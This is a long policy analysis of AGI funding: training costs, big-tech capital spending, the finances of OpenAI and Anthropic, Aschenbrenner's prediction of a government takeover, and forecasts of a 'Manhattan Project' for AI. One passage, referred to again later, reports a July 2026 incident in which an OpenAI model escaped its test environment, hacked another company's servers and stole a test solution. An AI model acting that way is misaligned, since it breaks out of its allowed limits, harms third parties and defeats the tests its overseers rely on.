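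Even the compute used to train existing models is uncertain, because the leading developers rarely publish it. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Sevilla's team made one estimate from the hardware Google probably had and another from the model's benchmark scores. The two estimates roughly agreed on 5 × 10^25 operations, but Sevilla said the figure could still be off by a factor of five.

The cost of AGI is far more uncertain, and who could pay depends on how high it is. At Berg and Ho's prices, hardware and other costs come to about $60 billion for a run of 10^28 operations, $600 billion for 10^29 and $6 trillion for 10^30. Spread over three years, the smallest run would cost $20 billion a year, which a single company can afford. The 10^29 run would cost $200 billion a year, somewhat less than an Apollo-sized budget. The 10^30 run would take nearly 7% of US GDP each year, and it's hard to see any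 government spending that in peacetime on a project that might fail.

OpenAI already has enough chips for the smallest of these runs. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the number in Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project. If OpenAI had used them all for one 100-day run, under Berg and Ho's other assumptions, it could have reached about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, but it would have had to turn away its customers and stop its other research.

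### The same result gets cheaper every year

Better algorithms and cheaper chips both lower the cost. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla estimated that developers needed about a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. Over the previous decade, machine learning chips had delivered about 35% more computing per dollar each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about four each year (3 × 1.35). A project that costs $1 trillion today would cost about $250 billion next year and $60 billion the year after.

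Training costs fell more slowly in one of Sevilla's own examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-2, an early language model, cost about $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later he trained an equivalent for about $700. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 140, or 2.7 a year. At this rate the $1 trillion project would still cost $370 billion after one year and $137 billion after two.

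Progress at the frontier may be slower than either rate. Sevilla's estimate assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally, which he doubts. Hardware prices can also rise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced sharply rising hardware costs that year.

Spending at the frontier has still kept growing, because developers use the savings to build larger models. Sevilla estimated that training compute grew about fourfold a year. Cheaper chips accounted for only a small part of that growth, and bigger budgets accounted for most of the rest.

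All this weakens the claim that AGI will cost more than private investors can pay, unless the claim specifies a date. A company that can't afford the last step in 2027 might be able to afford it in 2029 on the same budget. A government that paid in 2027 would mainly be paying to get AGI two years sooner. That might be worth a great deal to a government that feared a rival, even if it was worth very little to an investor who could wait.

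### What private companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the investment plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for 2026, which totaled $720–740 billion as of late October. The midpoint is about 2.4% of a US GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure that Berg and Ho's percentages imply, and slightly less of 2026's larger GDP. The four companies are therefore investing three times the share of GDP that NASA received at its peak, and six times the Manhattan Project's. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, gives figures for Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius that bring the total to about $973 billion.

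Not all of this spending is comparable with a national project. The companies build all over the world, so US GDP is only a rough basis for comparison. They are rivals, and each buys its own chips. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Much of the AI hardware is used to serve customers and never to train a frontier model.

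One developer's spending on research is a more useful measure. OpenAI's research compute comes to perhaps $25 billion in 2026. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, about five times as much as a year earlier.

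| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Eight technology companies, capital expenditure | $973 billion | 3.2% |
| Four largest of these | $730 billion | 2.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, scaled to 2025 | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to 2025 | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, research compute in 2026 | $25 billion | 0.08% |
| Anthropic, research and internal compute at its pace in early 2026 | $12 billion | 0.04% |

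An Apollo-sized project would cost far more than either developer's research budget, so Levin and Maas's claim about private means is still plausible for a single company at today's spending.

It may not stay plausible for long. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030 (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026). This leaves roughly $380 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. One private company has committed to spend nearly as much each year as a Manhattan Project scaled to the present economy. If two thirds of that went on research and internal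 use, as in early 2026, that would be about $78 billion a year.

OpenAI's plans are larger still. In February 2026 it told investors to expect it to spend around $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If the July figure covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, as OpenAI's cash forecasts do, it averages $171 billion a year.

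SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, may spend even more. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times report that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, more than the Apollo-sized budget. This would triple its investment in a year, and the figure is second-hand, so it is safer to treat it as an ambition than as a firm budget.

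### The largest companies have used up their spare cash

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet took in $498 billion from their operations and invested $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on the Turkish financial site hisse.net. In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over after investing. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in that period, but spent nothing on buybacks in 2026.

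Any further growth in investment has to come from higher earnings, loans or new shares, and the companies have begun to use all three. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they would earn. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion from investors, and SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

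Investors have started to object to heavy investment, though not at every company. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, in one day after its October results. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but growth in search had slowed and heavy investment had left it short of cash. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the previous year. Microsoft was also spending enormous sums, but its shares rose about 4% after it reported faster growth in its cloud business.

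A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, but it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Alphabet's fall also had a cause unrelated to data centres, so it's a poor measure of how much AI investment shareholders will accept. The reaction to Microsoft suggests that they will accept a lot as long as revenue grows along with the investment.

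### OpenAI and Anthropic depend on growth

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* (Milwaukee Sun) reports that OpenAI forecasts free cash flow of minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. In December 2026 the company was on track to burn $45 billion that year and another $40 billion in 2027. An earlier estimate for 2026 was $25 billion.

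It held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026. If the five-year forecast is right, it will burn about $233 billion from 2027 to 2030, so it needs to raise about $130 billion more. Stock and bond markets can easily supply that over four years. Meta alone hopes to raise nearly three quarters of that amount in one sale.

But OpenAI was already struggling to raise a much smaller sum. Tom's Hardware reports that the company first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had raised about $15 billion by early December. One of the expected investors was MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, so not all of the money was expected to be private.

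The forecast also assumes very fast growth. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. If revenue reached only half that, OpenAI would take in $52.5 billion less and could burn up to $92.5 billion in cash that year instead of $40 billion. It would spend less on serving customers, but its compute contracts would limit the savings.

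Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partner fees. Anthropic therefore earns a large margin on its existing models, and most of its compute bill is for developing the next ones.

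About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Investors had lent Anthropic money that they could convert into shares, and accounting rules counted the rising value of those shares as a loss for the company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, enough for more than a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Anthropic's share sale, proposed on 10 November, and a private sale to business partners would raise another $84.6 billion.

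Suppose Anthropic sold all those shares but its revenue then stopped growing. In the third quarter it took in about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. From late 2027 its compute commitments average $117 billion a year, $49 billion more than that revenue. Its cash and the proceeds from the shares, about $216 billion in all, would cover the gap for a little over four years, or less after staff and other costs. It could cancel some contracts early, including one with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion. Investors probably wouldn't put more money into a company in that position, but by then it would have spent at close to the Manhattan Project's rate for several years.

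The price investors would pay for Anthropic was already falling before the sale. Cyprus Mail reports that some investors' valuation of the company fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, and the price range in November implied a valuation of at most $1.02 trillion. At that valuation, Anthropic had to sell about 8% of itself to raise $84.6 billion, compared with about 4% at $2 trillion.

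Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it, as payment for what they supply. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute, and the private sale in November was to suppliers including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft. This helps Anthropic while business is good, but if demand for AI disappointed, its suppliers would earn less and have less to invest in it just when it needed them. Adding up the cash of all these companies therefore overstates how much they could spend in a bad year.

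### When spending meets a ceiling

Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. An example with assumed growth rates shows when this limit might start to matter. Suppose the four largest companies increase their investment by 40% a year from $730 billion in 2026. Their investment would reach about $1 trillion in 2027, which Fitzgerald thinks likely. The assumed growth rate is much lower than the 93% recorded in the first nine months of 2026. Suppose also that US GDP grows by 4% a year and the companies' operating cash grows by 24% a year, as it did in those nine months.

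| Year | Investment | Share of US GDP | Operating cash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $730 billion | 2.4% | $664 billion | $66 billion |
| 2027 | $1,022 billion | 3.2% | $823 billion | $199 billion |
| 2028 | $1,431 billion | 4.3% | $1,021 billion | $410 billion |
| 2029 | $2,003 billion | 5.8% | $1,266 billion | $737 billion |
| 2030 | $2,804 billion | 7.9% | $1,570 billion | $1,234 billion |

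The last column shows the gap that lenders and shareholders would have to fill, or that the companies would have to cover from savings. The gap for 2027 is of the same order as Bank of America's estimate of $163 billion. By 2029 it is more than three times the $218 billion of bonds that large technology companies issued in the first nine months of 2026.

If investors refused to fund spending above, say, 5% of GDP, the companies would reach that limit in 2029. They would spend about $1.7 trillion that year instead of $2 trillion, and afterwards their spending could grow only as fast as the economy. They could still buy more compute each year because chips would keep improving. If a dollar bought 35% more computing each year, the amount they bought would grow by about 89% a year before the limit and 40% a year after it. A tenfold increase would then take nearly seven years instead of three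 and a half.

A ceiling like this would slow private companies but not stop them, and better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. The 5% is also only an assumption. These companies could go on for longer if AI made them much more profitable, and investors might stop well short of 5% if a few large borrowers failed.

An Apollo-sized government contribution would raise the spending ceiling only slightly, from 5% of GDP to 5.8%, which equals about six months of spending growth at the rates in the example. It would do far more if one developer received all of it. In 2026, that $244 billion would have been nearly ten times OpenAI's estimated budget for research compute.

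### What a government could add

A government can help a developer in ways that private investors can't, and some require little public money. The most important may be pooling compute. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI chips under one organisation would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, even if nobody built any more chips. At the rate training compute has grown, that is about a year of progress. Private investors couldn't easily arrange this, because the companies are competing to build the same thing and competition law would probably prevent them from merging.

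Whether pooling would count as state funding depends on how the government got the chips. If it rented them, public money might well cover more than half the cost of development. If it ordered companies to hand them over without full payment, the companies' shareholders would bear much of the cost. Either way, the companies would lose business. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. If a project used all their chips for research, they would lose this revenue, which is nearly as much as the Manhattan-sized budget.

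A government could also give a project priority for power and chips, which would help because companies can't always spend the money they have. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and Anthropic has said it lacks the compute to meet customer demand. Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. The Defense Production Act could give a project priority for equipment and let it requisition electricity, much as the Manhattan Project had priority for scarce materials.

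American law gives the government less power over the supply of chips. In 2024, according to Sevilla, Nvidia designed about 90% of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured about 90% of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could make. The US government could move its own project ahead of Nvidia's other customers, but this would leave fewer chips for everyone else without increasing the total. Money might help increase supply. Sevilla thought TSMC could be reluctant to expand for AI because it feared demand wouldn't last, and a government could remove that fear by promising to buy the chips for years ahead.

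Finally, a government can accept losses that investors won't. It doesn't need a return on its money, so it could pay for a long safety pause or for a system too dangerous to sell. It could also step in if markets fell, perhaps with a backstop (a promise to cover losses or guarantee loans). The idea of a backstop caused a dispute over OpenAI in 2025.

Such a rescue might be decisive even if customers and earlier investors paid most of the cost. If the government supplied all of the roughly $130 billion that OpenAI still has to find by 2030, it would pay for about 15% of an $856 billion compute bill. If half of that bill were for research and the public money went only to research, it would cover about 30% of the research cost.

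## The argument that governments will take control for security reasons

A government might also step in while private money is still plentiful. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will take charge of AGI development because officials will come to see AGI as a weapon. He calls himself a believer in the private sector who would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. He makes an exception for AGI, but his main claim is that the takeover will happen whether or not it's a good idea. It depends on five premises:

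1. AI will improve fast enough to reach AGI around 2027, and soon afterwards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.
2. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of a few months could be enough, and by the early 2030s the present American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
3. Rival states, above all China, will try to steal the technology and build their own.
4. AI companies can't protect it from foreign spies, and officials won't let a chief executive command it.
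5. The government will notice late, then act quickly and on an enormous scale.

Aschenbrenner models the last premise on the Covid pandemic. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP, which would be over $3 trillion in today's economy.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected alarm about AI in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and a government project between late 2026 and 2028. He thought the trigger might be an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American labs. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time.

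Aschenbrenner thinks the government could take control without literal nationalisation. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI labs. He writes that the labs would merge "voluntarily", and puts the word in quotation marks himself.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an analysis of his predictions, compares his reasoning to a series circuit, in which one failed component stops everything. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The real figure would be somewhat higher because faster progress makes official alarm more likely, but the conclusion is still less certain than any single premise.

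### How well the premises hold up

The premise that AI will progress quickly has fared better than its early critics expected. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models couldn't reason, that good training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. This part of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date, though puzzle scores don't show that AGI will arrive in 2027.

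He warned about panic. Leaders who believe that a contest for survival will end within a few years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs. If they had another decade, they could spend it on safety research and diplomacy.

The military premise is much harder to test. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that superintelligence might not be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, and that rivals might sabotage an American project before it gained a decisive advantage. But Aschenbrenner's prediction only requires officials to believe that superintelligence will be decisive, even if they are wrong.

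Much of the evidence on espionage comes from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies can't freely spy on American companies, whereas Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does. Many of the interviewees are anonymous and the published report has redactions, so outsiders can't check much of this.

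Poor security doesn't by itself require a government project. Harris and Harris describe attacks that could disable multibillion-dollar infrastructure for six months on a budget of $20,000, and say that a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the weakness. A regulator could order companies to pay for the fix. Defending against a determined state is harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop such a state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

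Aschenbrenner thinks this help would amount to control in practice. It would mean extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. He also argues that governments would want control however good a company's security was. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, the head of a company that has it could overthrow the government, and no state would willingly leave a private executive with that power.

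### Control without payment

The security argument concerns who controls the technology and doesn't imply that private money will run out. Aschenbrenner predicts that Congress will "appropriate trillions for chips and power", but he doesn't say how taxpayers and the companies in the joint venture would split the cost. If Congress did appropriate trillions, public money would almost certainly cover more than half the cost of development. But a government could also control the project while the companies kept paying for it.

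Harris and Harris accept a similar security case, but they think the government would struggle to pay for all of a secure national project. When they wrote, the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year). A secure national project would cost significantly more. Investors have also already paid for the companies and equipment that the project would need, and they expect a return.

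Harris and Harris would let investors keep funding more capable models in exchange for a share of the profits from any model that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. If these cost half as much as the private spending, the government would pay $150 billion of a $450 billion annual bill. That would be a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project cost, but investors would still pay for two-thirds of the project.

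Private spending has since made it even less likely that governments will pay the full cost. The four largest companies planned to invest $730 billion in 2026, which is close to half of the discretionary budget implied by Harris and Harris's figures.

### A weapon or an input

Critics of Aschenbrenner have also objected that, by his reasoning, electricity, aircraft and computer networks should each have led to a Manhattan Project, but none did. Electricity powers the factories that make tanks and missiles, and modern armed forces can't fight without aircraft or computer networks. Governments have mostly been customers for these technologies, and often not the largest ones.

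They could do this because they only needed to keep the last few steps secret. A rival with plenty of electricity and metal still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. AI might work the same way. If a general model needs special tools, classified data and a lot of adaptation before it's useful in war, the armed forces can buy the model on the open market and guard what they add.

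The usual reply is that AI, like nuclear weapons but unlike electricity, has a hard step that a state can monopolise. For nuclear weapons, that step is uranium enrichment, which is expensive and difficult to hide, so a government that controls it can limit who gets a bomb. For frontier AI, it is getting enough advanced chips and running them together in a huge data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the two supply chains. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

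But the comparison with enrichment fails once a model has been trained, because a thief can copy its weights any number of times, while every new bomb needs more enriched uranium. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* adds that rivals may not need to steal anything. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could reason about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built it on a much smaller budget with the help of published research.

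Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for the same result. At the rate of progress that Jaime Sevilla estimated, a run that takes 10^28 operations today would take about 10^27 in two years. A government that wanted to keep its monopoly would have to control smaller and smaller clusters. It would still have some advantage, because a rival with few chips could run only a few copies of a model. The hard step might therefore give a state a lead of a year or two, but probably not a permanent monopoly.

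Recent events also make AI look less like electricity. According to Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column from July 2026, an OpenAI model under development escaped its testing environment, broke into another company's servers and stole the solution to a test problem. No military had adapted the model for this. If general-purpose models can already carry out attacks, guarding only the last few steps of production won't be enough.

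### When the alarm comes too late

A government can't monopolise a technology that many others already have. Officials might not become alarmed until AI can do AI research on its own. By then, several other developers may have enough chips and a model that is nearly as good. Seizing the leading company would stop only that company, and the others might catch up within a year.

Governments are more likely to take control if a weaker system alarms officials first. Suppose an AI can do many office jobs unaided but can't do original research, and a system that can do research needs far more compute. Officials would see the economic effects of the first system and could take control of the chip supply before anyone trained the second.

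The length of this gap depends on how much more compute the second system needs. Sevilla estimates that bigger training runs and better algorithms together multiplied the effective compute behind the largest models by about twelve each year. At that rate, developers would take about 1.9 years to increase effective compute a hundredfold and just over five months to triple it. If investment hit a ceiling and physical compute grew by only 40% a year, the hundredfold increase would take about 3.2 years. Governments would therefore have more time if private money had already begun to run short.

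How much time a government needs depends on what it wants to do. It could put officials inside a company within weeks, perhaps by offering help with security and threatening consequences if the company refused. Building secure facilities takes much longer, and Harris and Harris say lead times for essential infrastructure run to years. A five-month gap might be enough to take over an existing company, but a new national project would need several years.

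Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would act early enough. They think it would provide unprecedented sums only after AI had shown abilities obviously like those of a weapon of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to start a reasonably secure project. Aschenbrenner is unsure when the government would step in. He would prefer it to do so a couple of years before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but accepts that it may not notice until this is already happening.

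The date of a government takeover also affects who pays. Suppose an engineering effort costs $100 billion over three years, including $30 billion in the last year. A government that took over for the final five months and paid for everything from then on would spend $12.5 billion, an eighth of the total. It would control the finished system, but private investors would have paid for most of it.

### Why investors might hold back

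The threat of a government takeover could drive investors away and so bring in public money earlier. According to the *AI wars* column, the companies will lose vast sums if they are wrong about superintelligence, but if they are right, the result may be so powerful that Washington insists on monopolising it.

The risk of seizure could deter investors from a project they would otherwise fund. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project costs $100 billion, has a 25% chance of success and would be worth $600 billion if it succeeded. On average it returns $150 billion, so a patient investor might fund it. If there is an even chance that the government seizes a successful project and gives investors only their money back, the average return falls to $87.5 billion, which is less than the project costs. With these numbers, investors should pull out if they think the chance of seizure is above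 40% if the project succeeds.

The developer would then need public money to finish. A government that paid would have a stronger claim to control the result, which might drive away the remaining investors. So a widespread belief that the state will take over could make state funding necessary even if the markets had enough money.

If the government paid full market value for what it seized, the average return in the example would stay at $150 billion. Belfield thinks the United States would face strong legal and political opposition if it tried to pay less. Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian products based on superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed, so investors might lose several years of profits rather than everything. But investors would have to trust the government not to change the terms once it had control.

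There is little sign so far that fear of seizure is keeping investors away. Anthropic's valuation fell before its share sale in November 2026, but concerns about costs and growth could explain the fall. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can also earn money from current models. The threat of seizure matters most for a project that would earn nothing until the final system was ready.

### Four designs for a government project

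Proposals for government involvement differ in how much private ownership they would keep. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss a national project in which the US government would race to build superintelligence and try to stop everyone else from building it. The government might nationalise developers, start its own lab or form a partnership with companies. It could bring companies in by offering money, compute and help with security, or by using legal orders. Barnett and Scher think the government is likely to try something like this, but consider it too dangerous because it would leave little time to notice that the AI was escaping human control.

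Hastings-Woodhouse focuses on how to make a centralised project safer, for example with a board of technical experts that could block a training run. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. The project she describes could get its monopoly on compute through the Defense Production Act, so the government wouldn't have to buy the companies.

Belfield proposes an American-led partnership with allied countries and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Partners in that programme contributed different amounts and received different levels of access. The AI project would begin with a commitment to buy the next generation of chips and use them for a pilot training run. If the pilot worked, the partners would increase their investment and eventually absorb the remaining private projects. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and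 cost overruns.

| Design | Who would do the work | Where the money or compute would come from | What would happen to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national project (Barnett and Scher) | State lab, nationalised companies or a partnership | Past models are Manhattan and Apollo, at about 0.5% of GDP a year | The project absorbs or blocks them |
| Centralised project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | One project under direct government control | Compulsory contracts could secure the compute | They can't get enough chips for a frontier run |
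| National partnership (Harris and Harris) | AI labs, with a government department supervising | Investors fund capabilities, the state funds security and control | Investment moves into a single project |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Companies from several countries, led by the US | The US, its allies and private investors | They join once the pilot has succeeded |

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. The national project ranks first only on security, and the private project only on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate rather than a settled result.

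He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $2.3 trillion at their late-2026 valuations, roughly three times as much as Berg and Ho's whole Apollo-sized project. The money would also go to existing shareholders and wouldn't pay for chips or research. A government that only wanted AGI sooner could get much more for its money by funding the work directly.

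Seizing the companies cheaply could also cause a stock market crash, which Belfield thinks no American government would want. Technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, much of their value depends on AI, and a seizure would cut them off from the profits.

Belfield and Aschenbrenner also disagree about how governments respond to large threats. Aschenbrenner expects a response like the one to Covid. Belfield thinks AI looks more like climate change, a long-term problem for which American governments have refused to borrow trillions and have used limited public funds to attract private investment. If he's right, governments will probably share the cost with companies. An allied project could still be mostly state-funded even if no single government paid most of the cost. For example, the United States might pay 30%, its allies 25% and companies 45%.

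### The forecast at the end of 2026

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government project has only just begun. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of his technical predictions that it examined had come true or were on course by May 2026. For example, he expected AI models to improve by spending more time thinking about each problem, and OpenAI released its first model of this kind a few months later. He also foresaw that electricity would limit the growth of American data centres.

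Aschenbrenner's political predictions have been much less accurate. By May 2026 the labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. The government had loosened export controls on chips, although he expected it to protect the technology more closely. In January 2026, for instance, it began judging certain advanced chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It would have had little reason to do this if it expected AI to decide the next war.

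Berg and Ho noted in 2025 that the US Department of Energy had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. The government has also shown it is willing to coerce a developer. For example, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a dispute covered in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate companies raising private money in late 2026.

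Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late, so the lack of a project before 2026 is only weak evidence against his theory. The months after July 2026 are a better test, because OpenAI's model had by then broken into another company, and an AI system that hacks on its own is one of the triggers he named. The government responded with a voluntary White House accord and a new Super Intelligence Force, but five months later there was still no merger or crash programme. Congress had acted on Covid within weeks. This suggests that a dramatic demonstration isn't enough by itself, though the break-in may have done too little damage to frighten people, and a worse incident could still produce the response he predicted.

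### What forecasters expect

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked forecasters and subject experts how likely a US government-led project was to build and acquire a level of advanced AI it called AIR-10. The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11–61%.

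They thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave 4% each to a government lab and a nationalised company, and 3% to a government legally compelling a private company. The total is 34%, with about two thirds of it from the consortium and the contractor. This fits Aschenbrenner's idea of a defence contract better than it fits a seizure.

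The figures also suggest that investors face less risk from seizure than the earlier example assumed. If the chance of seizure were 7% (nationalisation and compulsion combined), the average return on the imaginary project would fall only from $150 billion to about $141 billion.

Prediction markets give a wide range of forecasts, partly because their questions differ. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast is *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*. It resolves "yes" only if a US government project moves at least 200 core researchers to a secure location, is primarily a national security project, and spends a trillion dollars on compute before the market closes. Another Manifold market, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, excludes relationships like the one between the government and military contractors, so Aschenbrenner's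 main prediction could come true without counting as nationalisation there.

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates "hard" from "soft" nationalisation. Hard nationalisation requires the federal government to acquire majority ownership and voting rights or exercise comprehensive control, for example by making all staff federal employees and classifying all research. Soft nationalisation requires at least one listed measure in two of three categories (management, operations and finance). Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority and federal licences for large training runs would together meet the soft definition. In September 2025 traders gave a 78% chance that at least one frontier company would meet the soft definition by January 2030, and a 47% chance that at least one would meet the hard definition.

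The soft definition could be met without any public spending on research, so even the 78% figure is very weak evidence about who will pay. The 47% is also hard to reconcile with Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which stood at 23% in the same month. That market resolves yes only if the federal government takes ownership or control of a major AI lab, and its deadline is only a year earlier. Both markets had few traders, so neither figure deserves much weight.

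Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, seem to think a large government AI project is more likely than a takeover. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. In the same month, the median answer to Anthony's (2020) *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was 22 November 2027. In July 2026, the median was 19 February 2028, with a range from July 2026 to July 2033. A government could launch its own project without taking control of a company, which may explain the difference.

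Some prediction markets do depend on how much governments spend. Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* required Congress to allocate at least $50–100 billion by 30 June 2025, and stood at 5% shortly before the deadline. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project* has a lower threshold: either government must invest $10 billion or more in a single AI project, or nationalise an existing lab worth more than that. In April 2026 its few traders gave this an 8% chance by 2026, 42% by 2027 and 77% by 2030. But $10 billion is less than half of what OpenAI probably spent on research compute in 2026, so a government could meet these terms while private investors still paid for most of the leading system.

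## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

Forecasters on these markets disagree partly about what counts as a "Manhattan Project". The original project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 and cost the US government about $2 billion at the time. Many people who expect governments to pay for the final stage of AI development treat the project as a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends on whether the reasons the government had to pay for the bomb also apply to AI.

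### How the government paid for the bomb

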